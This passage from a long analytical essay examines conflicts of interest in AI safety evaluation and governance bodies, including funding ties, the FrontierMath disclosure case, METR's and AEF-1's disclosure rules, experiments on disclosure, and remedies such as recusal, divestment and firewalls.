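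The accusation is also about the companies' funders, not payments from the companies themselves. A member who runs a non-profit might hesitate to criticise Anthropic if one of the non-profit's donors owns Anthropic shares, but the September brief was about Anthropic's rival OpenAI. To judge whether such a tie mattered, one would need to know who the member was, what the donor owned and which findings the member worked on.

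One tie between a panel member and OpenAI's money is already public. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, as co-president of LawZero. LawZero has a grant of up to £697,756 from the UK's Alignment Project, to which OpenAI contributed only after officials had vetted the proposals. The tie is therefore weak, and it plainly did not soften the brief, in which Bengio said the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". LawZero could benefit from such doubts, because it is trying to develop a safer way to build AI.

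### Whether opposed interests check one another

Defenders of intergovernmental panels can reply that everyone has some interest, so it is best to bring together people with opposed interests. A Google employee may play down a danger and a campaigner may exaggerate it, but each can challenge the other, and states could do the same.

The UN panel includes people whom some governments distrust. The United States objected to its creation, saying that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies and that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way". Ukraine supported the panel but worried that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. China wanted the panel to focus on helping countries build their own AI abilities. During the negotiations,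 developing countries had asked for some government guidance of the panel, which richer countries had firmly opposed. Nearly everyone agreed that large technology companies should not influence the panel.

Ressa said the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. A claim deserves more trust when people with opposed interests agree on it than when only one side makes it. For example, Barral, a Google executive, said in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful", a view that suits Google's interests. But The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that both co-chairs, neither of whom works for an AI company, also asked for a calmer discussion at the same event.

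A consensus rule is good at keeping out exaggeration, but it may also keep out a true finding that one group dislikes. Readers would then see a cautious report without learning what the panel left out or who objected to it.

Balancing opposed interests on a panel also doesn't correct for an interest that all its members share. The panel's members disagree about AI, but they and the officials who support the panel would probably all like it to matter. A Google employee who would challenge an inflated claim about extinction has less reason to challenge a claim that more UN reports are needed.

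The reply is weakest when one funder provides most of the money. If ten states each pay $500,000 towards a panel that costs $5 million a year and one withdraws in anger, the panel loses 10% of its income, which the others could replace. If one of the ten pays $3.5 million, its departure would probably end the work, and the other nine would know that when they argued with it in meetings.

### The International AI Safety Report

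The International AI Safety Report is fairly close to this second case. The British government commissioned it after hosting a summit on AI safety in 2023, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated experts to advise on it. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* describes it as UK-funded. The UK AI Security Institute has provided its secretariat, so the officials who organise the report work for the government that funds it.

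Bengio chaired the report and could decide its scope and choose its writers and senior advisers. In April 2025 the British government announced that Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded, would receive a £720,000 contract without competition. Kahl reports that the government's first reason was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair. The reason was practical, because the writers had to answer to him and Mila could employ them. The law also required an assessment of conflicts of interest, which officials prepared but did not publish. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law only required the government to confirm that it existed.

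The foreign advisers can object to a biased sentence, but they would have trouble replacing the chair or paying for a rival edition. Britain also has an interest, since it wants a reputation as a leader in AI safety and runs an institute whose importance depends on the risks being serious. But the report's writers had full discretion over its content, and they mostly summarise published research that anyone can look up. A preference of the chair or the government could most easily show in what they choose to emphasise, which is harder to check.

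The arrangement also affects how much weight agreement between official bodies deserves. Besides chairing Britain's International AI Safety Report and co-chairing the UN panel, Bengio sits on the EU's scientific panel on AI and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Each body may have had good reasons to choose one of the world's most respected AI researchers. But Kahl points out that later bodies may also have relied on the judgement of earlier ones, and outsiders cannot tell whether they did. Agreement between the UN panel and the report is therefore not fully independent confirmation, as with two grantees of one donor.

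### The network of AI institutes

National institutes have started to agree on how outsiders should test models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU. In 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

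UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes guidance on four topics: choosing goals and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and running and tracking the tests. The topics do not include who pays the evaluator, and an evaluator that owned shares in the company it was testing could follow all the advice.

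Still, some of the advice would make it harder to act on a conflict of interest. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start and score every model by the same criteria. If they adjust a test, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Such a record would make it hard to hide an attempt to tune the test until a client's model passed.

But the guidance covers only automated tests that someone else has already designed, and most of those measure what a model can do. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, most tests of AI agents, and the interpretation of results. Evaluators have a lot of discretion in these areas, so a conflict of interest could do more damage there. The institutes also would not be entirely neutral in writing a rule on conflicts, because the network's stated purpose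 includes supporting "confident adoption" of AI and some of its members take money or favours from the companies they test.

### The climate panel's conflict rules

The UN panel on AI can learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for 195 governments. Under the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), an author has a conflict if she could secure "a direct and material gain" from the outcome of an IPCC report. Someone with a conflict must normally resolve it or step aside. The IPCC treats strong views as a bias rather than a conflict if the author does not stand to gain from them personally, and it tries to balance them by choosing authors who disagree with each other. Bero and Grundy take a similar position on belief.

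The IPCC's policy applies only to current interests. If an author left an oil company last year and the tie can no longer reasonably affect her behaviour, it does not count. The EU's medicines agency is stricter and looks back three years. The IPCC also follows Thompson in not judging anyone's character or ability to stay objective.

In September 2026 the Guardian and other European media published an investigation of the 223 lead authors in the IPCC working group on reducing emissions. They found 20 cases that raised strong concerns, 11 of them with links to Saudi Arabia, according to the National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. Two of the authors work for Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. One is helping to write the chapter on energy systems, and the IPCC lists his affiliation as Imperial College London, where he has an honorary post. Five others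 are from a think tank that the Saudi government funds and the country's energy minister chairs.

Yet the IPCC's own committee had reported in March that no author for the next assessment had a conflict of interest. Kevin Elliott, who studies research ethics at Michigan State University, thought the policy did cover cases like that of the Aramco scientist on the energy chapter. The disagreement may come from the word "direct". An Aramco employee will probably earn the same salary whatever his chapter says, so a strict reader could conclude that he gains nothing directly. A reasonable outsider would still see a tie, because the chapter discusses how quickly the world should stop burning the oil his employer sells.

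Some ties are harder to classify. Bosmann-Delzon reports in *En el IPCC, el regalo envenenado del petróleo malasio para una copresidenta* that a co-chair of the same working group, the geologist Joy Jacqueline Pereira, accepted an environmental prize in 2024 from a Malaysian fund created by three oil companies. The heads of Petronas and of Shell in Malaysia sit on the board that chooses the winners. Past winners received 500,000 ringgit, or about €109,000, but the fund would not say how much it pays now. The prize honoured her work on climate change, and nothing shows that it influenced her. Because the payment is in the past, it might not count as a current interest.

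The policy covers individuals, but governments also have interests in the IPCC's findings. They approve its summary for policymakers line by line, so an oil-exporting state can contest a sentence that threatens its income, and states losing land to the sea can push back. This process lets states check each other and makes it harder for them to disown the result later, but it is slow, and a state with a lot to lose can bargain for weaker wording. The UN's AI panel has avoided review by the UN, although Tech Policy Press found it unclear whether governments might filter its reports some other way.

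### The World Health Organization's rules on donors

The World Health Organization (WHO) has gone further than the IPCC in limiting who can pay for its work. In 2016 its member states adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which covers companies, charities, universities and foundations. The WHO may not deal with the tobacco or arms industries. Other companies can give it money, but it cannot spend that money on setting norms and standards, such as a guideline on sugar intake. No programme may become dependent on company money, and companies cannot second staff to the WHO.

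Foundations have more freedom, as long as their governance and decisions are independent of companies. If a company has too much influence over a charity, the WHO treats the charity as a company. The WHO also publishes a register of the organisations it works with.

If the UN applied similar rules to AI, OpenAI could not pay for an assessment that set safety standards. The OpenAI Foundation could not either, because it controls OpenAI and would hardly count as independent of it. A foundation that merely owned a lot of Anthropic shares might still qualify, because independence under these rules depends mainly on who makes a foundation's decisions and much less on what it owns.

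Campaign groups complained about this gap in 2017, when the WHO's executive board admitted the Gates Foundation into official relations. They objected that the foundation's endowment held shares in food and drink companies. No food company controlled the foundation, but the shares gave it a financial interest in the WHO's advice on diet.

The rules also do little about earmarking. For years, member states' dues covered less than a fifth of the WHO's budget, and donors attached conditions to most of the rest. The Gates Foundation has been one of the largest donors and has earmarked much of its funding for polio eradication. Eradicating polio is a good cause and earns the foundation no profit, but it took up a larger share of the WHO's work than it might have if member states had funded the whole budget and set the priorities together. In 2022, member states agreed to raise their dues in stages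 to cover half of the core budget.

Donors can also bypass the framework by giving to the WHO Foundation, a legally separate charity that raises money for the WHO. The Foundation has accepted large anonymous gifts, so the public cannot check whether those donors have an interest in the WHO's advice. The framework also does not apply to governments, although they can earmark voluntary payments as tightly as any foundation can.

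## What disclosure does and where it falls short

Disclosure is usually the first remedy for a conflict of interest, because it takes little effort and lets the conflicted person keep working. But it leaves the tie in place. An evaluator who declares that Anthropic has offered her a job still has the offer. Her readers can take it into account only if the declaration is detailed enough and reaches them in time.

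### What readers need to know

A useful disclosure identifies who has the tie, what the tie is, how large it is, when it began and ended, and what the person did in the work. If an evaluator writes only that "some of our staff have relationships with AI companies", readers can do little except trust the whole report slightly less. Suppose it instead discloses that one of its six testers owns $2 million of OpenAI shares, ran the cybersecurity tests and had no part in the biology tests. Readers would then know to examine the cybersecurity results closely, and that this tie gives them no reason to doubt the rest.

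Readers who learn of a conflict of interest can look for another study by people without the same tie, check the particular choices that the tie might have influenced, or give the conclusion less weight. A government or a board that commissioned the work can also ask for a different tester. Because nobody else has tested the unreleased model and the evidence is confidential, most readers of an AI evaluation can only give the conclusion less weight, and they have to guess how much less.

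Disclosure also matters to people who contribute to the research, whether or not they read the final report. A mathematician asked to write problems for a test, or an employee asked for an interview, may want to know who is paying before agreeing to help.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. The grant was large for the funder too. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* put the funder's grants that year at "well over $100 million", not counting about $90 million for charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommended.

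Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) says the funder cared less about what the money would buy than about the partnership that came with it. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. Near the end, under "Relationship disclosures", the page says that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also discloses that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

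The disclosure is unusually frank in naming the people and their ties, including who shares a house with whom, but it is less clear about what these people did. Open Philanthropy writes that it judged OpenAI to be one of the two most suitable organisations "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and that it discussed the grant with its advisers. Two of the advisers worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy does not say whether they were among those consulted, or whether anyone without these ties reviewed the decision. A note at the top of the page discloses that OpenAI's staff read it before publication.

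Openness made the grant easier to criticise. The funder had disclosed the board seat on its own page, and Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, described the $30 million as the price of that seat. He also worried that OpenAI would draw attention and money away from groups working directly on aligning very capable AI. His objection would stand even if Karnofsky had never met the Amodeis, so more disclosure could not have resolved it.

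Disclosures also go out of date. In 2021 both Amodeis helped found Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and Karnofsky stayed at Open Philanthropy until April 2024. A reader relying on the 2017 page would have known about the family tie but not that it now connected the funder to a different company.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians to test AI models. Epoch announced it in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper on the benchmark thanking OpenAI for its support.

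Few people noticed until January 2025, when a user of the forum LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that many of its contributors had not known. Several of the mathematicians then said they had not known that OpenAI would have special access to the problems, and some were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's funding and access until about the time of o3's launch, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

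OpenAI's access to the benchmark was a bigger problem than its funding. A company that funds a benchmark without seeing it has little chance to cheat, whereas one that has the answers could train a model on them or learn which kinds of mathematics to focus its training on. Nothing shows that OpenAI did either, but a reader who saw only the December acknowledgement would have had no reason to ask whether it had.

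| What readers need | Open Philanthropy's page, March 2017 | Epoch's acknowledgement, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the tie | Karnofsky, two advisers and a fiancée, by name | OpenAI |
| What it is | A shared house, advisory posts, an engagement and a board seat | "Support" |
| How large | $30 million, with a board seat | No amount |
| When | At the time of the grant | After the problems were written |
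| Role in the work | Karnofsky's future role, but not who advised on the grant | No mention of ownership or access |

After the facts became public, Epoch set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that it could check the company's scores independently. It also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started. When it later added a harder tier of 48 problems, it reported that OpenAI had the solutions to 28 and that Epoch had withheld the other 20. Readers could then compare a model's results on the two groups, which is more useful than knowing only that OpenAI is a funder.

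In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. Epoch used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model with more computing power, so the lower score is not evidence that OpenAI had cheated in December. But people who had just learned about the funding could easily take it as confirmation of their suspicions, so late disclosure can damage trust even in results that may be sound.

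### Coefficient's and METR's policies

Coefficient's written policy requires much more disclosure than its 2017 announcement contained, but guarantees most of it only to colleagues. The public summary, posted under Coefficient's old name, Open Philanthropy, covers any actual or perceived conflict between a person's private interests and their official duties. Staff who investigate grants must keep a list, updated at least once a year, of relevant family members, romantic partners, close friends, previous employers, mentors, mentees and anyone who supports them financially.

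Lawyers review the list with the organisation's leaders and decide which ties need action. The investigator may have to tell the other people who approve the grant about the tie, accept an independent reviewer or withdraw. The decision depends on how strong the tie is, how biased it could look and whether a suitable replacement exists. Staff must disclose gifts worth more than $50 that they cannot politely refuse, and may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

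Under these rules, a grant investigator who lived with two employees of the grantee would have to list both. The policy realistically expects staff in a small field to have friends among the grantees, and it addresses how to handle those friendships. But the summary does not commit Coefficient to disclosing particular conflicts to the public, so an outsider can see that Coefficient has a procedure but not whether it used the procedure for a given grant. The summary also deals with the interests of staff, whereas a donor's Anthropic shares are an institutional conflict, which an investigator could leave out and still complete her list correctly.

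METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. To decide which conflicts matter, staff follow a policy that Bak-Coleman quotes. They write down the full details of any conflict among the people working on an assessment, and how each of those people contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published all of it.

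This is close to Thompson's standard for a perceived conflict, and it usefully makes staff write down the details before deciding whether those details are embarrassing. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider. People who know a colleague to be honest may imagine an outsider who knows it too. METR could reduce this risk by asking a few real outsiders, such as a journalist or a research ethics scholar, to judge some past cases.

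Bak-Coleman uses METR's test to ask whether METR and other evaluators are independent as organisations. The passage he quotes is narrower, because it applies to the staff on a particular assessment. All of those staff could pass the test while METR still had donors whose wealth depends on the company being assessed. Bak-Coleman's question is fair, but METR's policy does not clearly settle it.

### AEF-1 and recent employment

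The AI Evaluator Forum published a common standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. It sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations and comes with a checklist that evaluators can fill in for each report. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says METR staff contributed to the standard. So the organisations that wrote the rules are among those that have to follow them. Doctors and accountants have often written their own rules too. Practitioners know where the problems are, but they have a reason to avoid rules that would embarrass them.

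About a year later, Bak-Coleman published a detailed criticism of AEF-1, which people involved in the Forum had pointed him to in response to his first essay. The standard is about 19 pages long, while the conflict rules of the leading medical editors' committee take about one. He says the standard ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that about a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work. He invents an evaluator whose conflicts no question on the checklist would specifically identify: the evaluator has given his shares in an AI company to his sister, takes money from their father, an investor in the company, and receives a job offer from her during the evaluation.

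The checklist's least defensible gap seems to be in its employment question, which covers only people who "simultaneously" work on the evaluation and for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, finished a consulting contract last week or has an unsigned job offer can truthfully answer no.

Journals solve most of this by setting a cutoff period. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, treats an interest as relevant if it existed in the 48 months before a paper's submission. For a report submitted in December 2026, that would reach back almost to the launch of ChatGPT. Recent employment can also leave a financial tie, because people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

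Bak-Coleman gives two examples. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o and other models on mental health. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist does not include his old job at OpenAI. Neither example is evidence of bias, and both men's experience was probably useful. That is a reason to disclose it, since a *PNAS*-style rule would still have let both men do the work.

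Section 2.4 of AEF-1 is broader than the checklist question, requiring the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job offer from the developer is surely a potential conflict, so an evaluator who hid one would break the standard even if they had filled in the checklist correctly. Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist but would be wrong to say that AEF-1 permits people to conceal job offers. However, the general requirement leaves each evaluator to decide what is relevant, while a checklist is meant to remind people of things they might prefer to overlook.

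### The evaluator who was discussing a job

Bak-Coleman's most serious example comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR confidential data and let it interview staff so it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. One member of the evaluation team was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

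Both facts can be true, because talking about a job is not the same as having one. METR does not seem to have hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosures section of METR's own report. But the case shows how an answer on a form can reassure readers when the question is the wrong one, since a reader who looked only at the checklist would have learned nothing about the talks.

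Readers could better judge how much the talks mattered if they knew when the talks started, whether Anthropic had made an offer, how senior the evaluator was and which findings the evaluator worked on. An engineer who spent an hour preparing data would raise less concern than someone who wrote the conclusions. It would also help to know whether METR considered taking the evaluator off the project.

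The direction of any bias is hard to guess. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The report came out while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Investors might have liked the finding, but people worried about AI would have found it alarming. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator who only wanted to please a future employer would probably have left that out.

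Readers could not check much of this. METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and included a table of what it could and could not discuss. Much of that evidence could also support more than one interpretation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others speed up.

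METR disclosed both the job talks and the redactions, but a sceptical reader could not set the job talks aside and check the reasoning, because the evidence was secret. Readers had to rely on the judgement of the people who had seen it, one of whom was discussing a job with the company. In a case like this, disclosure is not an adequate substitute for keeping that person from working on the conclusions.

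### Competitors, relatives, access and donors

Bak-Coleman finds four other gaps in AEF-1, and they are not equally serious.

The first concerns competitors. Section 2.2 bars the developer whose system is under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, but it does not bar the developer's rivals. OpenAI could control a group that evaluates Anthropic without breaking this rule, although another part of the standard would require the group to disclose a competitor's shares. Bak-Coleman's example is Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI, but he acknowledges that nothing shows Anthropic controls Goodfire.

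American heart specialists have a better rule for the guidelines they write. A tie to a company counts as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline, and anyone with such a tie can join the discussion but not vote. The AI Evaluator Forum has since moved in this direction. Its September 2026 open letter says that embedded evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which would cover rivals as well as the host. The Forum could close the gap in AEF-1 by adding that wording to it.

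Relatives and friends are harder to write rules about. The standard's specific questions about family shareholdings seem to cover only spouses and dependants, so an evaluator whose brother runs the company under test could answer every question without mentioning him. Coefficient's internal lists show that an organisation can ask about siblings, close friends and mentors without much difficulty. Publishing the answers raises a privacy problem, because an evaluator's friend has not agreed to have the friendship described in a safety report. The evaluating organisation could publish the type of tie and the steps it took in response, without naming the friend.

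Disclosure also falls short when evaluators hope for future access to a company's models. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 cannot deal with this, and he is probably right, but no other disclosure rule could either. Every evaluator who needs unreleased models has this conflict, so a sentence admitting it would soon become boilerplate. Disclosing the terms of access would be more informative, such as whether the company has promised access for another year and whether it can end the arrangement without giving a reason.

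According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 also lets an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret, so a shareholder's money can reach the evaluator through a foundation without appearing in the evaluator's report. METR's public list of supporters, for example, names the Survival and Flourishing Fund but gives no amounts and does not mention Jaan Tallinn's Anthropic shares.

An evaluator cannot force its donors to publish their investments, and may not know what those investments are. But it could ask any donor who provides more than, say, 5% of its income to declare holdings in the companies it evaluates, and disclose which donors refuse. This would take little effort and would address the financial tie that critics mention most.

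The Forum does not seem to have answered the second essay publicly. Its defenders could fairly say that AEF-1 is explicitly a set of minimum conditions, that it covers access and transparency as well as independence, and that some Forum members disclose more than it requires. METR's account of the job talks supports the last point. But outsiders are likely to take a completed checklist as a sign that someone has checked for the common conflicts of interest, and recent employment is one of the most common.

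### When disclosure makes advice worse

All these policies are based on the assumption that disclosing a conflict at least does no harm. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with nearly 150 students at Carnegie Mellon University.

Some of the students were estimators, who saw several jars of coins briefly from a distance and earned money for accurately guessing the value of the coins in each. Others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and suggested values to the estimators. Cain and colleagues paid one group of advisers according to how accurate the estimators were. They paid the rest more when the estimators guessed high, and told only some of the estimators about this incentive. The advisers knew whether the estimators had been told. The figures are rounded averages.

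| How the advisers earned money | Advice | Estimators' guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

The incentive raised the advice by about $4, and disclosing it raised the advice by about $4 more. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, guessing about $6 below it, compared with $3 for those who did not know. But this extra discount was smaller than the extra exaggeration, so they guessed higher and earned less than estimators who had not been told.

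Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects people to discount her advice may inflate it to compensate. She may also feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. The estimators may have found it hard to ignore a number once they had heard it, even when they knew it was unreliable. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, reports later experiments in which advisers thought biased advice was more acceptable after disclosure.

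Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener to follow the advice. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after learning about a conflict but could become more likely to follow the advice, because refusing would have suggested that they thought the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when they learned about the conflict from somebody else, decided in private or had a chance to change their minds. It probably has little effect on someone who reads an evaluation at home, but it may affect an official whom an evaluator briefs in person. California has just passed a law to create a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio. If the registry listed evaluators' ties, officials could learn about those ties from the state before a briefing.

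More encouragingly, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to avoid one if they would have to disclose it. This may be the most useful effect of disclosure, but readers would not see it because there would be no conflict to report. For example, an evaluator who knew that her report would mention any talks about a job might put them off until she had finished the evaluation.

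Some researchers have found that disclosure has hardly any effect. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) titled their experiment *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*, after its result. *Patient Responses to Physician Disclosures of Industry Conflicts of Interest* (Rose and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with nearly 2,000 patients. Letters about doctors' ties to industry made patients better informed but did not noticeably change their trust or whether they kept their appointments. Results were also mixed among doctors who read about sponsored trials.

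The coin experiment is therefore not a reason to keep conflicts secret. Evaluators should also behave better than the students who gave advice in it, who were anonymous and had no reputation to lose. METR publishes its reports under its own name, several colleagues work on each one, and a later incident could show that a report was wrong. The students also knew exactly which answer would earn them more money, which evaluators often don't know.

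In one respect, though, readers of a heavily redacted AI evaluation report are in much the same position as the estimators in the experiment, who had to rely on the advisers because they could not see the jar properly. These readers know about the conflict and would like to correct for it, but they cannot see enough of the evidence to know by how much.

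## Recusal, divestment, firewalls and changing who pays

Disclosure leaves readers to correct for a conflict of interest themselves. Stronger remedies keep the conflicted person out of the decision, end the tie that creates the conflict, restrict what a funder can do with its money, or have someone without an interest in the result pay instead. These remedies are also more burdensome, and none removes every kind of conflict.

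### Recusal

A grantmaker who recuses herself takes no part in a decision where she has a tie. If a former flatmate applies for money, she tells her colleagues, hands over the file, and stays out of the discussion and the vote. Some funders might let her answer factual questions first, which lets them use some of her knowledge but also gives her a chance to argue for the applicant.

Recusal works well for an occasional personal tie, because the funder loses only one person's judgement on one decision. It does nothing about an institutional conflict. If a foundation owns Anthropic shares, everyone who works there has the same reason to protect its budget, so no unconflicted colleague can take over. The foundation would have to pass the decision to another funder.

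Recusal can also cover too little. Proposals compete for the same money, so a grantmaker who leaves the room while her friend's proposal is discussed can still vote against its rivals. To remove the conflict, she would have to stay out of every comparison between her friend's group and the others, and perhaps out of the whole funding round.

Recusal is hard to manage in a small field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of a panel's five members has a 40% chance of a tie to any given applicant. On average three members can vote, but for about 32% of applicants fewer than three can. Real ties are also likely to cluster around the best-known organisations, so the panel would lose the most members on some of its largest grants. The funder could bring in outside reviewers, but this takes time, and anyone who knows the work well probably knows the applicants too.

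A funder also has to decide which ties call for recusal. The US drug advisory committees that recused people for their opinions ended up favouring industry each time. A grantmaker should step aside from decisions involving a friend, a recent employer or a company in which she holds shares, but recusing her for her views on AI risk as well would deprive the panel of expertise without removing a conflict.

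### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Divestment ends a financial tie, so the person can keep working on the subject. The best-known example in AI policy comes from the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that included safety and audit requirements for advanced AI models. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill and helped draft it.

On 19 July 2024 the news site Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, which had launched publicly that week. Pirate Wires argued that the company's safety tools "seem positioned to provide the type of auditing data the bill would require". Six days later Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company denied that its business depended on the bill. It took no position on SB 1047, would not design products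 to meet the audit requirements, and promised never to become "an AI compliance auditing company".

Even if Gray Swan kept that promise, a law that made developers take safety more seriously could have increased demand for its security products. Hendrycks therefore had a financial interest that a reasonable outsider would have noticed, although nothing shows that he supported the bill to enrich himself. Gray Swan said the divestment was meant to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict". Thompson dislikes this kind of wording. On his account, the conflict was real whatever Hendrycks's motives, and giving up the shares ended it.

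Divesting may have been expensive for Hendrycks. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten values the equity at about $20 million, but this is an admirer's figure for shares in a very young company. He had been more careful from the start with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. He told TIME that he advised it for $1 a year and held no equity, to avoid conflicts of interest. He still had that arrangement in April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025).

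After divesting, he still advised two companies that new AI rules could affect, and he presumably wanted both to do well. He also divested after the bill had been drafted, too late to undo any influence the shares might already have had. Ian Hogarth's arrangement with the British government handled timing better, because it fixed the price of his shares on the day he took office.

Little evidence suggests that the divestment changed the debate. Fortune (2024) reports that opponents such as the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li objected to the bill's potential to stifle innovation, a concern unrelated to Hendrycks's shares. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

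Divestment would remove the conflict a foundation has when it owns shares in a company its grantees evaluate. The foundation would give up any later rise in the shares' value, which could have paid for more safety research. Large holders may also have to wait to sell, as Anthropic's founders do. A foundation that cannot sell all its shares could still sell most of them, and would then have much less to lose from a critical report.

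### Firewalls

A firewall lets an organisation accept money from an interested party while limiting that party's influence over the work. Different types of firewall protect different stages of that work.

A separate selection committee stops the donor from choosing the recipients, but the donor usually still chooses the subject, as Open Philanthropy did to some extent in its programme with the US National Science Foundation. The UK's Alignment Project has a selection board but also lets funders score applications by their own criteria, so its firewall is incomplete.

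Some evidence from finance supports separating the people who judge from the people who win business. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang of two teams at one credit rating agency. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

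Publication rights protect an evaluator's findings. A contract like METR's with Anthropic lets an evaluator publish without the company's approval, apart from a few kinds of redaction. But this right does little if the company or donor can end the project before the evaluator has found anything, so an evaluator also needs secure funding.

A fixed grant for several years provides some of that security. In the earlier example of an evaluator with $5 million of future income at stake, a harsh report that raised the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points had an expected cost of $1 million. If the funder had already committed itself to four of the five years, only $1 million would be at stake:

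0.20 × $1 million = $200,000

The funder can no longer stop paying a group that does poor work, and the evaluator will worry about renewal again as the grant runs out. Paying in advance is a simpler version of the same idea. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required upfront payment for their ratings, presumably so that a company could not hold back the fee if it disliked the result.

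The last kind of firewall limits any one donor's share of an organisation's income. An evaluator can risk annoying a foundation that provides 20% of its income, but probably not one that provides 80%. In AI safety, though, a cap could cost organisations a lot of funding because so much of the money comes from one source. With a 30% cap, a group that has raised $1 million elsewhere can accept only about $430,000 from its largest donor. The cap should also take account of interests that donors share. Moskovitz and Tallinn are separate donors, but an evaluator that got 30% of its income from each would depend on holders of Anthropic shares for 60%.

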